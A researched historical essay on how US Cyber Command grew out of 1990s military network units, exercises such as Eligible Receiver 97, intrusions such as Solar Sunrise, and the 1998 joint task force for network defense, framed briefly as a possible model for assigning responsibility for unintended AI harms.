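# The Creation of US Cyber Command and Whether AI Misbehavior Could Follow the Same Path

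## Military networks before 1997 and how US forces are commanded

United States Cyber Command is the military headquarters that directs American operations on computer networks. It protects the Defense Department's systems, supports other commanders in the field, and defends the country against major attacks through networks. U.S. Cyber Command's *CYBER 101* (2022), a short official history, dates the command's creation to May 21, 2010, when the Defense Department merged two smaller organizations, one for attack and one for defense. In 2018 it became a combatant command, the highest kind of US operational headquarters, though twenty years earlier the country had nothing like it. Some part of the government may also eventually need to take responsibility for harmful or unauthorized actions by AI systems that no person intended, and Cyber Command's creation is one possible model for how that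 could happen.

### Who supplies forces and who commands them

The US military separates the job of producing forces from the job of using them. The services (the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, and since 2019 the Space Force) recruit people, train them and buy their equipment. Combatant commands direct those people in operations. Some commands cover a region, such as Central Command in the Middle East, and others cover a function, such as Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. Their commanders take orders from the President through the Secretary of Defense. The service chiefs advise but do not run operations. For example, the Air Force trains a pilot and buys the aircraft, but Central Command orders the pilot's missions over Iraq. Cyber forces later followed the same pattern. According to Warner's *US Cyber Command's First Decade*, the services man, train and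 equip the teams that Cyber Command employs.

A combatant command can have a subordinate unified command, a standing headquarters with people from several services. Cyber Command was one of these, under Strategic Command, from 2010 to 2018. The Secretary of Defense or a commander can set up a joint task force for a single mission, which also draws on several services but is usually smaller and less permanent. Combat support agencies do specialized work for the whole department and command no combat forces. The two most relevant here are the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects US national security systems, and the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's shared network infrastructure.

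Computer networks did not fit this scheme well. Because the services are responsible for equipment, they bought, connected and ran the computers. Combatant commanders depended on those computers in every operation but had little say over them and sometimes knew little about them. James Bryan, an Army general, took over the communications staff of Pacific Command in about 1998. He recalled in the Atlantic Council's *Lessons From Our Cyber Past* (2012), a panel of early commanders of military network units, that he could not see the state of the networks in the Pacific and usually learned of trouble when somebody's call failed to go through.

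### Attack, exploitation and defense

Military writers divide work on networks into attack, exploitation and defense. Network attack disrupts an opponent's computers. In 1996 the Defense Department's official definition was "operations to disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy" the information in computers and networks, or the machines themselves. Network exploitation is spying, in which the intruder copies data from the computers and tries to leave everything running. Network defense protects one's own machines by closing flaws, watching for intruders and removing them.

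Exploitation, attack and defense can all start from the same access. Suppose an intelligence service finds a flaw in a widely used operating system and uses it to gain an administrator's rights on a foreign server. An operator can then copy the mail on the server, which is exploitation. The same operator can type a different command to erase the mail or stop the server, which is attack. The operator's own side probably runs the same operating system, so its defenders also learn what to patch, and the stolen mail may reveal what the server's owners are planning against them.

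In the spring 1997 issue of *CRYPTOLOG*, the National Security Agency's in-house journal, William Black, the NSA director's special assistant for information warfare, wrote that code-making and code-breaking had both improved after the government put them in one agency following the Second World War. He expected the same gain from working on attack, exploitation and protection together. The NSA could now work on all three, because the Secretary of Defense had given it authority to develop attack techniques on March 3 of that year. Another writer in the issue added that the agency's customers and targets now used the same network and equipment, with the same vulnerabilities.

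The technical point is sound, but the people who made it had an interest in a larger role for their agency, and they left out some conflicts among spying, attack and defense. An attack that crashes a server also cuts off any spies who were reading it. Spies also have a reason to keep software flaws secret, because a flaw soon stops being useful to them once defenders patch it everywhere, but that secrecy leaves the flaw open in US systems too.

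US law divides the same work between two titles of the US Code, which collects the general and permanent federal statutes. Title 10 governs the armed forces, and Title 50 holds much of the law on intelligence. In the Pentagon, "Title 10" became shorthand for military operations, which commanders order through the military chain and the armed services committees of Congress oversee, and "Title 50" for intelligence activities, which the intelligence committees oversee. The shorthand is rough, since the Secretary of Defense has powers under both titles and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, but the distinction still affected what units could do. An intelligence unit could break into a foreign network and look around, but a unit needed Title 10 authority and a commander's order to do damage there as part of a military campaign.

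### Who worked on network security

Intelligence organizations were the first to work on computer security. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, their "tiger teams" tried to break into and take control of several of the most advanced computer systems of the day, and succeeded every time. The NSA and the Air Force then paid computer scientists to look for a provably secure system. Nobody produced one, but the effort created a community of specialists and, in time, official security ratings for commercial products. From 1992, federal agencies could process national security information only on operating systems rated "C2" or better, which was not a demanding level.

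Emergency response teams began as a response to the Internet worm of November 2, 1988, a program that copied itself from machine to machine. It caused the first significant disruption of the internet, which was then mainly a research network sponsored by the Defense Department. In January 1989 a federally funded coordination center opened at Carnegie Mellon University to diagnose attacks and help other organizations form their own teams. Military units were among the first to form them. The Defense Intelligence Agency set up a team for its classified network, and in late 1992 that team moved to DISA and took on responding to incidents across the department. Each service also started building its own team.

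These teams, together with software that monitored networks for suspicious behavior, found intrusions that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The Energy Department's team helped discover that hackers had entered at least 34 Defense Department computers between April 1990 and May 1991. Investigators identified the hackers as Dutch teenagers who had reached a logistics system. The teenagers had offered to sell Saddam Hussein what they could do with that system for $1 million while the United States was preparing for war with Iraq, but Iraq did not respond.

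Most of the people who could have kept such intruders out worked elsewhere, in the services' communications and computing branches. They chose the settings, managed the passwords and installed the patches, but few had much security training. The Army regarded its Signal Corps as a support branch that kept networks available to commanders. The Air Force's communications command had more than 54,000 people at 457 locations in December 1989, but in October 1990 the Air Force put communications staff under the operational units they served, and the command shrank to fewer than 8,000. The Navy was even more scattered, with 28 commands separately developing and running their own computer systems by the turn of the millennium. The officers who did much of this work ashore needed no formal training for it.

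Auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) tried to measure the result. In their 1996 testimony to Congress, *Information Security*, they estimated that the department might have suffered as many as 250,000 attacks in 1995, and that hackers got in 65 percent of the time. The first number is an extrapolation, because DISA believed that staff detected and reported only a small fraction of attacks. The auditors' judgment of the cause is better supported. GAO's full report, also titled *Information Security*, called the training of users and network administrators "haphazard". Air Force investigators reached a similar conclusion in 1999 after reviewing the previous year's cases in which an intruder had gained full control of a machine. Most traced back to staff who had not followed security policy or a response team's advice, and the investigators could definitely class only 13 percent as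 unpreventable.

### The 1992 directive and the units it produced

On December 21, 1992, Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Atwood issued a directive titled "Information Warfare". The directive that replaced it, the Department of Defense's *Information Operations* (1996), gives its number as TS-3600.1, where TS stands for top secret. Atwood wanted forces that could win quickly by gaining an information advantage over an opponent, and he wanted them to develop ways "to corrupt" enemy information systems. Nextgov's *Pentagon 1992 Memo Detailed Information Warfare Strategy* (2014) took this as proof that the Pentagon put attack ahead of defense from the start.

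That may be true of information warfare in general, but the directive had little to do with computer networks. It listed five methods for use against enemy command systems, all supported by intelligence and all older than the computer: operational secrecy, deception, psychological operations, electronic warfare and physical destruction. Network intrusion came to be treated as part of information warfare only over the next few years, as officers noticed that it was the only new method among them.

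Secrecy made the idea of information warfare harder to spread. Colonel Brian Fredericks, who headed the Army staff's information operations division, wrote that security rules limited understanding of it from the start, and that the Defense Department long had no approved unclassified definition. The *Information Warfare/Information Operations Study* (1995), from the multi-service Air Land Sea Application Center, found that the services had instructions to "organize, train, and equip" for information warfare but no specific guidance on what that might involve.

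So each service fitted the idea into what it already did. The Army tied it to its plan for a digital battlefield. Air Force writers extended the doctrine of strategic air power to it, and some already described information as a realm of operations like the air. The Navy tied it to its constant presence overseas, which would let it act early in a crisis. The Marine Corps put its main effort into protecting its own systems, with firewalls and awareness training, and set about placing people in the other services' centers. The principal new units were these:

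| Unit | Start | Parent organization | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Information Warfare Center | September 1993 | Air Force intelligence | Sent support teams to commanders, analyzed weaknesses, helped protect Air Force systems |
| Naval Information Warfare Activity | July 1994 | Naval Security Group, the Navy's codebreakers | Developed new techniques and tools |
| Land Information Warfare Activity | 1994 or 1995 | Army Intelligence and Security Command | Helped Army units plan, tested their defenses, ran the Army's response team from 1996 |
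| 609th Information Warfare Squadron | August 1995 | 9th Air Force, a combat formation | Attack and defense for one region |
| Fleet Information Warfare Center | October 1995 | Atlantic Command | Protected fleet systems, housed the Navy's response team |

(The Air Land Sea Application Center dates the Army unit to the fall of 1994; other accounts have 1995.)

The Air Force center, the Naval activity and the Army activity all grew out of signals intelligence, the interception of communications, because the services had been developing intrusion detection and incident response there. About half of the Air Force center's first staff came from signals intelligence. This background gave the new units people who understood intruders, but it also separated them from the communications staff who ran the networks and could fix vulnerabilities. Despite the word "warfare" in their names, the three units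 mostly advised and supported other people's operations.

### The 609th Information Warfare Squadron

The 609th was the exception. It grew partly out of a plan for Haiti in 1994, when the United States was preparing to restore the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, by force. A new information warfare branch at the Air Force's combat headquarters, run by Colonel Walter Rhoads, a pilot, worked on the plan with the service's information warfare center. A junior officer at the center, who had once manipulated the phone system to make free calls, worked out how to tie up every telephone line in Haiti. The country's air defenses communicated by telephone, so this could have let American aircraft fly in undetected. A delegation led by former President Jimmy Carter then persuaded Haiti's military rulers to step down, and the Air Force never used the plan.

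It impressed Major General Kenneth Minihan, who commanded the Air Intelligence Agency. Minihan and Rhoads began to press for a squadron with Title 10 authority, one that could take part in a campaign as a combat unit does. In August 1995 the Air Force ordered the squadron formed at Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina, under the 9th Air Force, which supported Central Command, and Rhoads took command of the squadron.

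No one had been trained for such a unit. Five of the first ten members had a background in computers or networking, and the two leaders came from traditional combat specialties. In April 1996 the members took a three-day course on computer networking. The squadron reviewed the Defense Department's own courses, found them mostly irrelevant and spread across too many places, and bought commercial training for that summer instead.

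The squadron both attacked and defended. Speaking from memory some fifteen years later, Rhoads estimated at the Atlantic Council panel that about 70 percent of its people worked on defense and 30 percent on offense, while the split of mission time was roughly the reverse. Outsiders at the time would have heard little about the offensive work, because members could not discuss it outside a secure room and the squadron's publicity dealt with defense. Rhoads also gave a practical reason for keeping the two together. Defenders under attack gather information about the attacker, which the offensive side can use to decide where to strike back, provided the attacker has been correctly identified.

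The squadron supplied both the attackers and the defenders in the exercise Blue Flag 98. A National Research Council committee observed the exercise and described it in *Realizing the Potential of C4I* (1999), a study of military command and communications systems. The committee thought the defenders did their work well, but the attackers still overwhelmed them. The attackers even downloaded the air tasking order, the plan that assigns missions to aircraft, before headquarters had transmitted it. Rhoads described a very similar success, within a two-hour window, but dated it to February 1996, two months before the squadron's first networking course. The date may therefore be wrong, and the two accounts may describe the same exercise.

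The committee learned that squadron members had to serve on defense before they could join the attackers, so the more experienced people ended up on offense. The committee thought this was backwards, and pointed out that NSA analysts must have experience breaking codes before they design any. It considered the argument that troops learn most from the best opponents, and that the Army trains its units this way. It answered that a commander in a real war has to decide where the best people go, that units fight as they train, and that the best people belong on defense. The committee also noted that the attackers had not needed their sophistication to win, so the exercise is better evidence of weak defenses than of skilled attackers.

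Other units also had weak defenses. During another exercise that the National Research Council committee describes, attackers put up a graphic display to show an operations center that they had penetrated its systems. The staff thought it was a joke and laughed. Organizers usually placed tight limits on such attackers because they feared the attacks would stop the whole exercise.

The 609th, the first American combat unit for network warfare, lasted about three years. The Air Force closed it soon after Blue Flag 98, although it had a good reputation. In June 1998 senior leaders reorganized information operations to save money and positions. Most of the squadron's work returned to the Air Intelligence Agency in San Antonio, which Minihan had once led, and one of the agency's wings took it over.

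### Authority over the networks

In the mid-1990s, many offices shared formal responsibility for the networks. The Air Land Sea Application Center listed them in December 1995. One division of the Joint Staff, the headquarters staff that serves the Joint Chiefs, handled offensive programs and another handled defensive ones. DISA generally managed the protection of command systems, but the services carried it out. A board under the Deputy Secretary of Defense discussed policy and law. The Air Force was still reviewing how to divide the work among its own offices. Much of the equipment was outside military control. The National Research Council cites a 1994 estimate that more than 95 percent of military and intelligence communications traveled over the facilities of public carriers. A Defense Science Board panel concluded the same year that nobody was responsible for protecting the commercial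 systems on which the country depended.

An intruder who moved from an Air Force base to a Navy yard and then to an Army depot would have crossed three chains of command. The Air Force's response team could have alerted the Navy's, and DISA's team could have warned everyone, but none of these teams could order another service to disconnect a machine or install a patch. The combatant commander whose operation depended on those machines couldn't either. Until the department created its first joint task force for network defense in 1998, no one below the Secretary of Defense and the deputy secretary held that authority across all the services.

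## The 1997 exercise, the 1998 intrusion and the first joint task force

Kenneth Minihan, the Air Force general who had pressed for the 609th squadron, spent the mid-1990s trying to persuade other senior officers to take computer security seriously, first as the Air Force's chief of intelligence and then as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. He made little headway. Expert panels were giving similar warnings. The Defense Science Board's *Report of the DSB Task Force on Information Warfare (Defense)* called for "extraordinary action" because the Defense Department depended more and more on its networks and its doctrine assumed that they would stay available.

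The warnings relied on estimates, such as GAO's extrapolation of 250,000 attacks a year, and a commander could read them and still believe his own machines were safe. Many officers also regarded computer security as a support job. In 1995, Pentagon skeptics joked that information warfare was just computer security with a budget.

Minihan became director of the NSA in February 1996, which gave him staff who could break into the commanders' own computers and show them the result. He proposed adding such an attack to Eligible Receiver, a series of exercises that the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran without notice to test how headquarters handled a crisis.

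### Eligible Receiver 97

Navy Captain Michael Sare led the "red team", the group that plays the enemy in an exercise, which consisted of about 25 people from the NSA. About six months before the exercise, with the deputy secretary of defense's permission, they began exploring the department's unclassified networks and some classified ones. Wherever they got in, they left a short note in a file to prove it and did no damage. They then picked the systems they thought they could control and built the exercise's events around them. The rules barred them from using inside knowledge, because they were playing a realistic opponent. John Campbell, the Air Force general whose Joint Staff office handled the aftermath, told the Atlantic Council panel that this rule held as far as anyone can restrict clever people from the NSA.

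*Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reconstructs the scenario from declassified papers. In it, North Korea, Iran and Cuba were attacking the United States to make it change its policies toward them. The organizers only simulated the attacks on civilian power and emergency telephone systems in cities such as Chicago and Los Angeles, but they worked from an assessment of real weaknesses. Role-players staged a ship hijacking, and the script included physical attacks on two satellite tracking stations in Guam and Hawaii, one involving hostages. Participants also watched a professionally produced daily news program about the imaginary crisis.

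The intrusions into military systems were real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a later set of briefing slides, lists six priority targets: the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, the Defense Logistics Agency, and the Pacific, Space, Transportation and Special Operations Commands. The red team blocked services, changed and removed data, and interrupted e-mail and telephones, all with commonly available hacker tools. According to SC Magazine's summary of a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, the team got into the National Military Command Center on the first day and found that many Department of Defense systems had very simple passwords or needed no login. Some staff gave out passwords over the telephone, and the team found other passwords in the trash. The Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, the briefing written just after the exercise,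 includes a schedule of assistance visits to all six targets between June 23 and July 3, so the team probably got into all of them.

The Joint Staff had scheduled two weeks for the exercise and kept another two in reserve, but it ended after four days because the red team had already succeeded. The Joint Chiefs give the dates as June 9 to 13, while Campbell remembered it lasting about ten days. Keith Abernethy, who ran the red team's targeting, said that the defenders were "on the run by the third day" and that the team had done only about 30 percent of what it could have.

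Eligible Receiver had an obvious bias as an experiment, because the agency whose director wanted to prove the danger also supplied the attackers. Censors have blanked out most of the after-action briefing, so outsiders cannot check how many machines the team controlled. The exercise also could not show how likely a foreign government was to try the same thing. But it is still good evidence that defenses were weak, because the team used publicly available tools and found passwords that any administrator could have changed.

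The exercise also tested the department's response. Intrusion detection software worked well, but reports of its findings arrived two weeks late. Major General Byron, a Marine, wrote in his observations that it was hard to tell a crime from a directed attack, and therefore hard to decide whether the military or the police should respond. The Joint Chiefs concluded that the department had no structure or process for coordinating its own defense.

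By July 2, briefers had taken the results to the combatant commanders, the services and a presidential commission on critical infrastructure. Campbell's office gathered recommendations and presented them to General Peter Pace, the Joint Staff's director of operations. The recommendations concerned organizations scattered across the department, none of which could take the main responsibility. Pace ended the meeting early and sent the briefers to work out who should lead.

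### Solar Sunrise and Moonlight Maze

They still had no answer on February 3, 1998, when monitors at the Air Force Information Warfare Center noticed an intruder at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington. Investigators from the Joint Staff, the FBI, DISA and the NSA soon found more intrusions. They called the case Solar Sunrise because the attackers exploited a well-known flaw in Solaris, a widely used operating system.

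The attackers followed the same steps at one site after another. They probed a server to see whether it had the flaw, used the flaw to get in, and planted a program that gathered data. Later they came back to collect the data, which included many network passwords. They concentrated on domain name servers, which translate computer names into network addresses.

Officials worried more about the timing of the intrusions than about the technique. The FBI's *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), a February 18 advisory to field offices, noted that the intrusions were continuing while the country prepared for major military operations. Those preparations concerned the Persian Gulf, and some of the intruders' traffic passed through the United Arab Emirates. The affected networks were unclassified, but the military ran its transportation, pay, medical and supply systems on them. The National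 Security Archive (2023), a nongovernmental research group, quotes Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre calling the intrusions the "most organized and systematic" attack the Pentagon had yet seen.

Analysts thought ordinary hackers were the most likely culprits, since the intruders had done no damage and some of their behavior resembled a hacker game, but they could not rule out a coordinated attack. The intruders hid their origin by passing through several machines, and legal limits slowed the search. On February 26 the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-old boys in California, one of whom said they "did it for the power". On March 18 Israeli police arrested a young man known as "The Analyzer", who had helped the boys.

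Hamre's description looks exaggerated in hindsight, and the direct harm was small. But for more than three weeks, with a war possibly about to start, the Defense Department could not tell whether the intruders were two teenagers or a hostile state. It also still had no one in charge of the response. CTOvision's *JTF-CND to JTF-CNO to JTF-GNO to Cybercom* recounts that nobody could combine what the services, the criminal investigators and the intelligence agencies each knew. The Information Operations Response Cell, which handled major incidents, was a group under Campbell's office in the Joint Staff. The Joint Chiefs' slides on the case called for a standing response team.

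Soon after the discovery of Solar Sunrise, Hamre gathered about 30 people in the secretary's conference room and asked who was in charge. According to Campbell, who ran the Joint Staff's information operations office, people had been asking that question at meetings for about a decade. Campbell could not remember whether he had raised his hand or jumped because somebody poked him. James Bryan, who was also there and later succeeded him in command, thought somebody had kicked Campbell's chair.

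Another series of intrusions did point to a foreign state. *Moonlight Maze* (1998), a December memo by FBI agents in Cincinnati, describes an intruder who appeared to come from Russia, passed through the University of Cincinnati's computers, and copied sensitive but unclassified files from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. The FBI's *UNSUB(S); Army Research Lab* (1999) records that investigators went to Moscow the following spring. An FBI official later confirmed the case to the Senate. The journalist Chalmers reported that the attacks seemed to come from the Russian Academy of Sciences and took place only during Moscow business hours, and that Russia's foreign intelligence service denied knowing about them. Researchers have since connected one of the intruders' tools to Turla, a hacking group active in the 2010s, but IT-Online described the link as unproven.

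Moonlight Maze was a far more serious case of espionage than Solar Sunrise, but it probably did little to bring about the task force. In *Bullet Background Paper on Computer Network Defense-Joint Task Force (CND-JTF)*, Healey (1998), an Air Force captain who worked on the plans, named only Solar Sunrise and Eligible Receiver as the events that had exposed the lack of central control.

### Choosing an owner

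The search for an organization to take charge had begun before Solar Sunrise. By November 1997 the services' operations deputies, the senior officers who represent each service on operational questions, were considering several options. One was to enlarge the Joint Staff's response cell. But the cell was part of a staff and commanded no forces, and Martelle writes that the exercise and then Solar Sunrise showed it could not cope with a fast-moving crisis.

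DISA seemed the natural choice technically because it already monitored the department's networks around the clock. But as a combat support agency it was outside the chain of command, so the services did not have to obey it. JTF-GNO, a later successor to the task force, gave this reason for rejecting DISA in the official history it produced when it closed in 2010. The NSA, another combat support agency, had the same problem. Campbell later recalled that the services did not want any outside agency telling them how to run their networks, and that giving the job to DISA or the NSA was out of the question.

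The head of an existing combatant command would have had the right kind of authority. But no command was a natural fit for network defense, so choosing one would have taken time. Combatant commanders were also protective of their own regions and might have resented instructions from another commander.

That left a new joint task force. The Air Force's chief of staff had been promoting one since November 1997, according to *Organizing for Information Warfare*, a set of Air Force planning slides. The task force's commander would report to the Secretary of Defense and give orders to units that the services assigned to him. Campbell said the planners took great care to make it "doctrinally correct". Under military doctrine, commanders work for commanders, so a service could not object to the task force on principle, as it could to an agency. Even so, Campbell doubted the plan would have survived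 without protection from Hamre and Admiral Dennis Blair, the director of the Joint Staff.

The planners then had to decide where to put it. One possibility was San Antonio, home of the Joint Command and Control Warfare Center, a multi-service unit close to the Air Force Information Warfare Center. Part of its staff had started out by attacking friendly systems in order to make commanders aware of their weaknesses, as *Defending Against C2W and IW Attack*, a newsletter article from the period, explains. Campbell said that the Air Force fought hard for the mission and had thought about the problem more than any other service. In May 1998 the operations deputies endorsed San Antonio. (Accounts differ on whether this meant locating a new task force there or, as the National Security Archive (2019) has it, expanding the existing center.)

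DISA's director, Lieutenant General David Kelley, then countered by offering the task force his agency's operations center in the Washington area, which already had the monitoring equipment and round-the-clock staff. The location was also close to the department's leaders, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the FBI's center for protecting infrastructure. On July 23, 1998, the Joint Chiefs overruled their deputies, ordered the creation of a task force and chose DISA as its host. The department announced the location on August 11.

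The planners also made the task force's commander the vice director of DISA, so he could call on the agency's technicians as well as give orders to the services. This avoided the objection to DISA while keeping its expertise. The Joint Chiefs regarded the arrangement as temporary and expected to eventually place a more permanent organization under one of the combatant commands.

### The staff

Secretary of Defense William Cohen approved the charter of Joint Task Force–Computer Network Defense on December 4, 1998, and the unit began work on December 30 under Campbell. According to the Department of Defense's announcement that day, *Joint Task Force on Computer Network Defense Now Operational* (1998), the unit was responsible for defending the department's networks "from intruders and other attacks". It reported to the Secretary of Defense, and its first act was to send a message across the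 department's networks declaring its mission.

The task force was tiny, with 19 planned posts according to Healey's October 1998 slides, *CND-JTF Update*. Ten were for operators, meaning officers from combat specialties such as flying, five were for intelligence staff and only four were for communications specialists. The task force would borrow most of its technical knowledge from DISA. This mix caused some of the bitterest arguments in the working group. Campbell, a fighter pilot who had expected another flying assignment, defended it, arguing that combat commanders would not listen to a unit without operational people. He thought it better to start with officers who had that credibility and teach them about computers, and some of them took courses at James Madison University. He also admitted that the leaders soon realized this was not enough and brought in people with real technical skill.

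The plan grew slightly before the launch. Campbell's Joint Staff office had wanted to keep the unit small by sharing DISA's lawyers and criminal investigators, but the Air Force insisted on a full-time military lawyer, who could advise a commander on matters such as rules of engagement, and on full-time law enforcement and counterintelligence staff. Healey's *Talking Paper on Joint Task Force-Computer Network Defense* (March 1999) confirmed that the Air Force got both and put the number of posts at about 25. Route Fifty's *Cybervillains come under fire* (1999) put the staff at 24.

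Robert Lamb, the task force's former chief of staff, recalled in Route Fifty's *Cyber Command grew from 12 years of work* that only about 13 people had arrived to fill those posts by the day of the launch. He said everyone knew that even 25 was too few, but "it was all we could get at the time".

### The power to give orders

The task force had so few people that it depended on its authority over other units. Each service had to name a component to carry out the task force's orders on that service's networks. The planners had expected the services to offer their emergency response teams. The Air Force did, and put its team under the commander of its Information Warfare Center. In October 1998 Healey thought the Army and Navy would probably name their communications commands instead, with their information warfare units in support. The components still varied widely in structure in early 2000.

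Under the draft plan, the task force's power to give orders depended on a new alert system called INFOCON, short for "information condition", the network equivalent of the DEFCON scale of readiness for war. At level Bravo or above, the task force could direct the service components. Below that, it could only coordinate. The threshold was fairly low, since heavy scanning of the department's networks or an attack with no effect on operations could qualify as Bravo. In a memorandum on the system, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed "shared risk" among its basic assumptions. An intruder who gets into one service's badly protected machine can often use it to reach the other services' networks, which is a good argument for letting one commander act early.

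The task force was mainly concerned with what the planners called strategic attacks, those that crossed the boundaries between services, commands or agencies, or that had widespread or critical effects. The directors of DISA and the Joint Staff wanted it to have more day-to-day control. The Air Force would accept this only if it kept control of incidents confined to its own networks. Combatant commanders thought outside direction of their network defenses came close to meddling in their theaters, so the task force would normally only coordinate with them, though the draft charter left a loophole for direct orders. The intelligence agencies agreed to report incidents and accept coordination. The task force could not launch its own attacks.

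The Navy objected most strongly. It opposed giving the task force any power to direct other units, and it would not agree to the charter because both of the top jobs were going to the Air Force. Campbell was to command, and the nominee for deputy was Colonel Walter Rhoads, who had led the 609th squadron. The Navy proposed requiring that the two posts go to different services, and was ready to offer the head of its Fleet Information Warfare Center as deputy. Most of what is public about this dispute comes from Healey, who was representing a rival service, and the Navy may have had better reasons than he suggests. By March 1999 he was reporting that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps all supported the task force, although he expected its dealings with the services to be "rough and acrimonious at first".

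### What the task force left out

Representatives of DISA and the Joint Staff's communications directorate wanted the task force to prevent intrusions as well as respond to them. They proposed that it run red teams, look for vulnerabilities and check the security of networks before an attack. The services strongly resisted. Healey agreed that these functions were critical but held that they were not part of the task force's "computer network warfighting role". The Air Force drew the same distinction in its planning slides, which described network defense as facing outward and engaging an enemy, and patching, maintenance and system administration as inward-facing and passive.

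The Air Force staff had a serious argument for treating network defense as an operational job. Unlike a storm or a broken cable, a live opponent changes his methods when the defenders respond. If hackers threatened a network carrying images to F-117 stealth aircraft, a technician might shut it down to protect it and ruin the day's missions, so someone who understands the missions has to weigh the risk. Air Force communications officers disagreed, and saw network defense as part of network management that should stay with the rest of security.

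The argument about F-117s explains why a commander should direct the response to an attack, but not why that commander should have no say over the precautions beforehand. The red team in Eligible Receiver had exploited poor passwords and known weaknesses, and the teenagers in Solar Sunrise had used a well-known flaw. Better maintenance would have stopped much of both. The new task force could organize a response to the next similar intrusion, but the job of preventing it stayed mostly with DISA, the services' communications staff, and a coordination office created in January 1998 that had little power. DISA did develop a process that required every system administrator in the department to acknowledge alerts about vulnerabilities and report on compliance.

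### The first year

The Melissa virus, which spread by e-mail in the spring of 1999, was an early test. It struck on a Friday, so the Defense Department had a weekend to react, and the department's emergency response team, now under the task force, had a patch within 12 hours. "We were lucky it wasn't very damaging," said Colonel Larry Frank, the task force's chief of operations, in Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999). Explaining the division of labor with DISA, Frank said, "We don't fix the computers," and named command authority as one of the things the task force added.

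Some of the task force's most useful early work was less dramatic. Bryan, who then ran Pacific Command's communications staff, remembered that it published a common set of terms for network incidents within a few months. Until then, two headquarters could both report a "root-level" attempt (an attempt to gain full control of a machine) and mean different things. The task force also raised defenses during NATO's operations in the Balkans and led the department's preparations for the Year 2000 computer bug.

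The planners had aimed for the task force to reach full capability by June 1999. The National Security Archive says it did so that month, but JTF-GNO's history gives the date as October 1. That October the task force came under Space Command, in the first of several reorganizations that led to Cyber Command. Its staff stayed in the Washington area with DISA.

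## How cyberspace came to be called a domain of war

The planners of the 1998 task force had insisted that military operators should defend networks, but the Defense Department had not yet decided what a network was in military terms. Officers could see it as equipment for the communications staff to maintain, a means of influencing an enemy, or a place where forces could fight. Over the next ten years the department came to adopt the last view. It now calls cyberspace a "domain", a setting in which forces operate and fight, like land, sea, air and space.

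### Information as a realm

The Air Force made the comparison first. In 1995 its chief of staff and its civilian secretary signed the foreword to *Cornerstones of Information Warfare*, a paper by Major Andrew Weaver, who soon became operations officer of the 609th squadron. Weaver began with the difference between deceiving a person and altering a record. A commander who wants an enemy to believe in a nonexistent wing of combat aircraft would traditionally build fake runways and parking areas, but the enemy must notice them, take them for real and act on the mistake. Someone who can get into the enemy's database can simply add the wing there. An intruder could also mark a bridge as destroyed, and the enemy's planners would reroute their supplies although nobody had bombed it.

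Weaver called this "information attack" and pointed out that Air Force doctrine had no place for it. He argued for including it by comparing information with air. The air had always existed, but nobody could conduct widespread military operations in it before the Wright brothers. Weaver thought computers had now made such operations possible in information, as aircraft had in the air. He also wrote that information has its own "motion, mass, and topography", a claim that is harder to understand.

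Weaver thought each service was best placed to choose its own methods of information warfare, and he did not conclude that the new realm needed its own command. Air Force doctrine did not treat air warfare as a single mission, because aircraft contribute to many missions, and he thought the same of information warfare. The analogy with air began in his paper, but people later used it to argue for a single joint command.

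Others were already using the word "cyberspace". In *Thinking Out Loud About Cyberspace* (1997), William Black, an NSA official, predicted that almost every action in the physical world would have a counterpart in cyberspace, and that "The Future of Warfare is Warfare in Cyberspace." Jordan Branch, a political scientist, quotes Black in *What's in a Name?* (2020), which traces the military's vocabulary through decades of public and declassified documents. The Army was more cautious in its 1996 manual on information operations, which described a "global information environment" that technology was changing quickly but did not call it a realm like land or air.

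Robert Gourley, a naval intelligence officer, thought the metaphor had been taken too far. In a September 1997 article, reprinted in CTOvision's *The Devil is in the Details* (2010), he gave officers seven tests for judging briefings on information warfare. The first was whether a briefing relied too much on metaphors. He wrote that a network is a physical construct that moves energy according to the laws of physics, and that strictly speaking nobody can fight in cyberspace any more than they can "'walk' inside a Picasso painting".

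Gourley worried that a briefer who talks about injecting a virus into an enemy's oil industry might never explain how the virus would get there. If a spy would deliver it, officers should ask whether the spy is already in place, because networks of agents take years to build. He also thought that many staffs could take up information warfare without substantial reorganization.

By 2010 Gourley wished he could take back parts of the article, and he welcomed the new Cyber Command. His example concerned the size of the threat. News reports had linked malicious software on ground computers to an airliner crash, which he would have called impossible in 1997. But he did not withdraw what he had said about metaphors.

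### From information to cyberspace

Official doctrine at first categorized network operations by their purpose. Warner writes that in 1996 the Joint Chiefs decided to treat network attack and defense as parts of "information operations", along with psychological warfare, electronic warfare and operational secrecy. This made some sense, since a leaflet, a radio jammer and a computer virus can all mislead the same enemy commander. But it grouped a fast-changing technical specialty with jobs that needed quite different people.

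In 2000 the Joint Chiefs' *Joint Vision 2020* described information as a place, predicting that operations in "the information domain" would become as important as those on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Even the word "domain" was fairly new, as Branch points out. The National Security Act of 1947 had distinguished land, sea and air operations, and nobody needed a general word for them until there was something to add to the list. But "information domain" was an awkward term, because *Joint Vision 2020* also described information as a target, a weapon and a resource, and commanders had depended on information long before they had computers.

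Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld approved the Department of Defense's *Information Operations Roadmap* on October 30, 2003. It still treated network operations as part of information operations, but it recommended a trained career workforce, a long-term strategy of layered network defense, and a more mature capability for network attack. *Rumsfeld's Roadmap to Propaganda* (Adair, 2006) noted that censors had blacked out the passages on network attack in the copy the National Security Archive published in January 2006.

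The Roadmap's most famous instruction was "We Must Fight the Net", the first of three urgent priorities that the blog Rough Type quotes. The BBC took this to mean that the Pentagon saw the internet as something like an enemy weapons system. Warner quotes the phrase from a passage about defending the department's own networks, which the department would fight "as it would a weapons system". Fighting a network in this sense means keeping it working under attack, as sailors do when they fight a ship. The Roadmap's aim that a damaged network should degrade gracefully rather than collapse fits Warner's reading much better than the BBC's.

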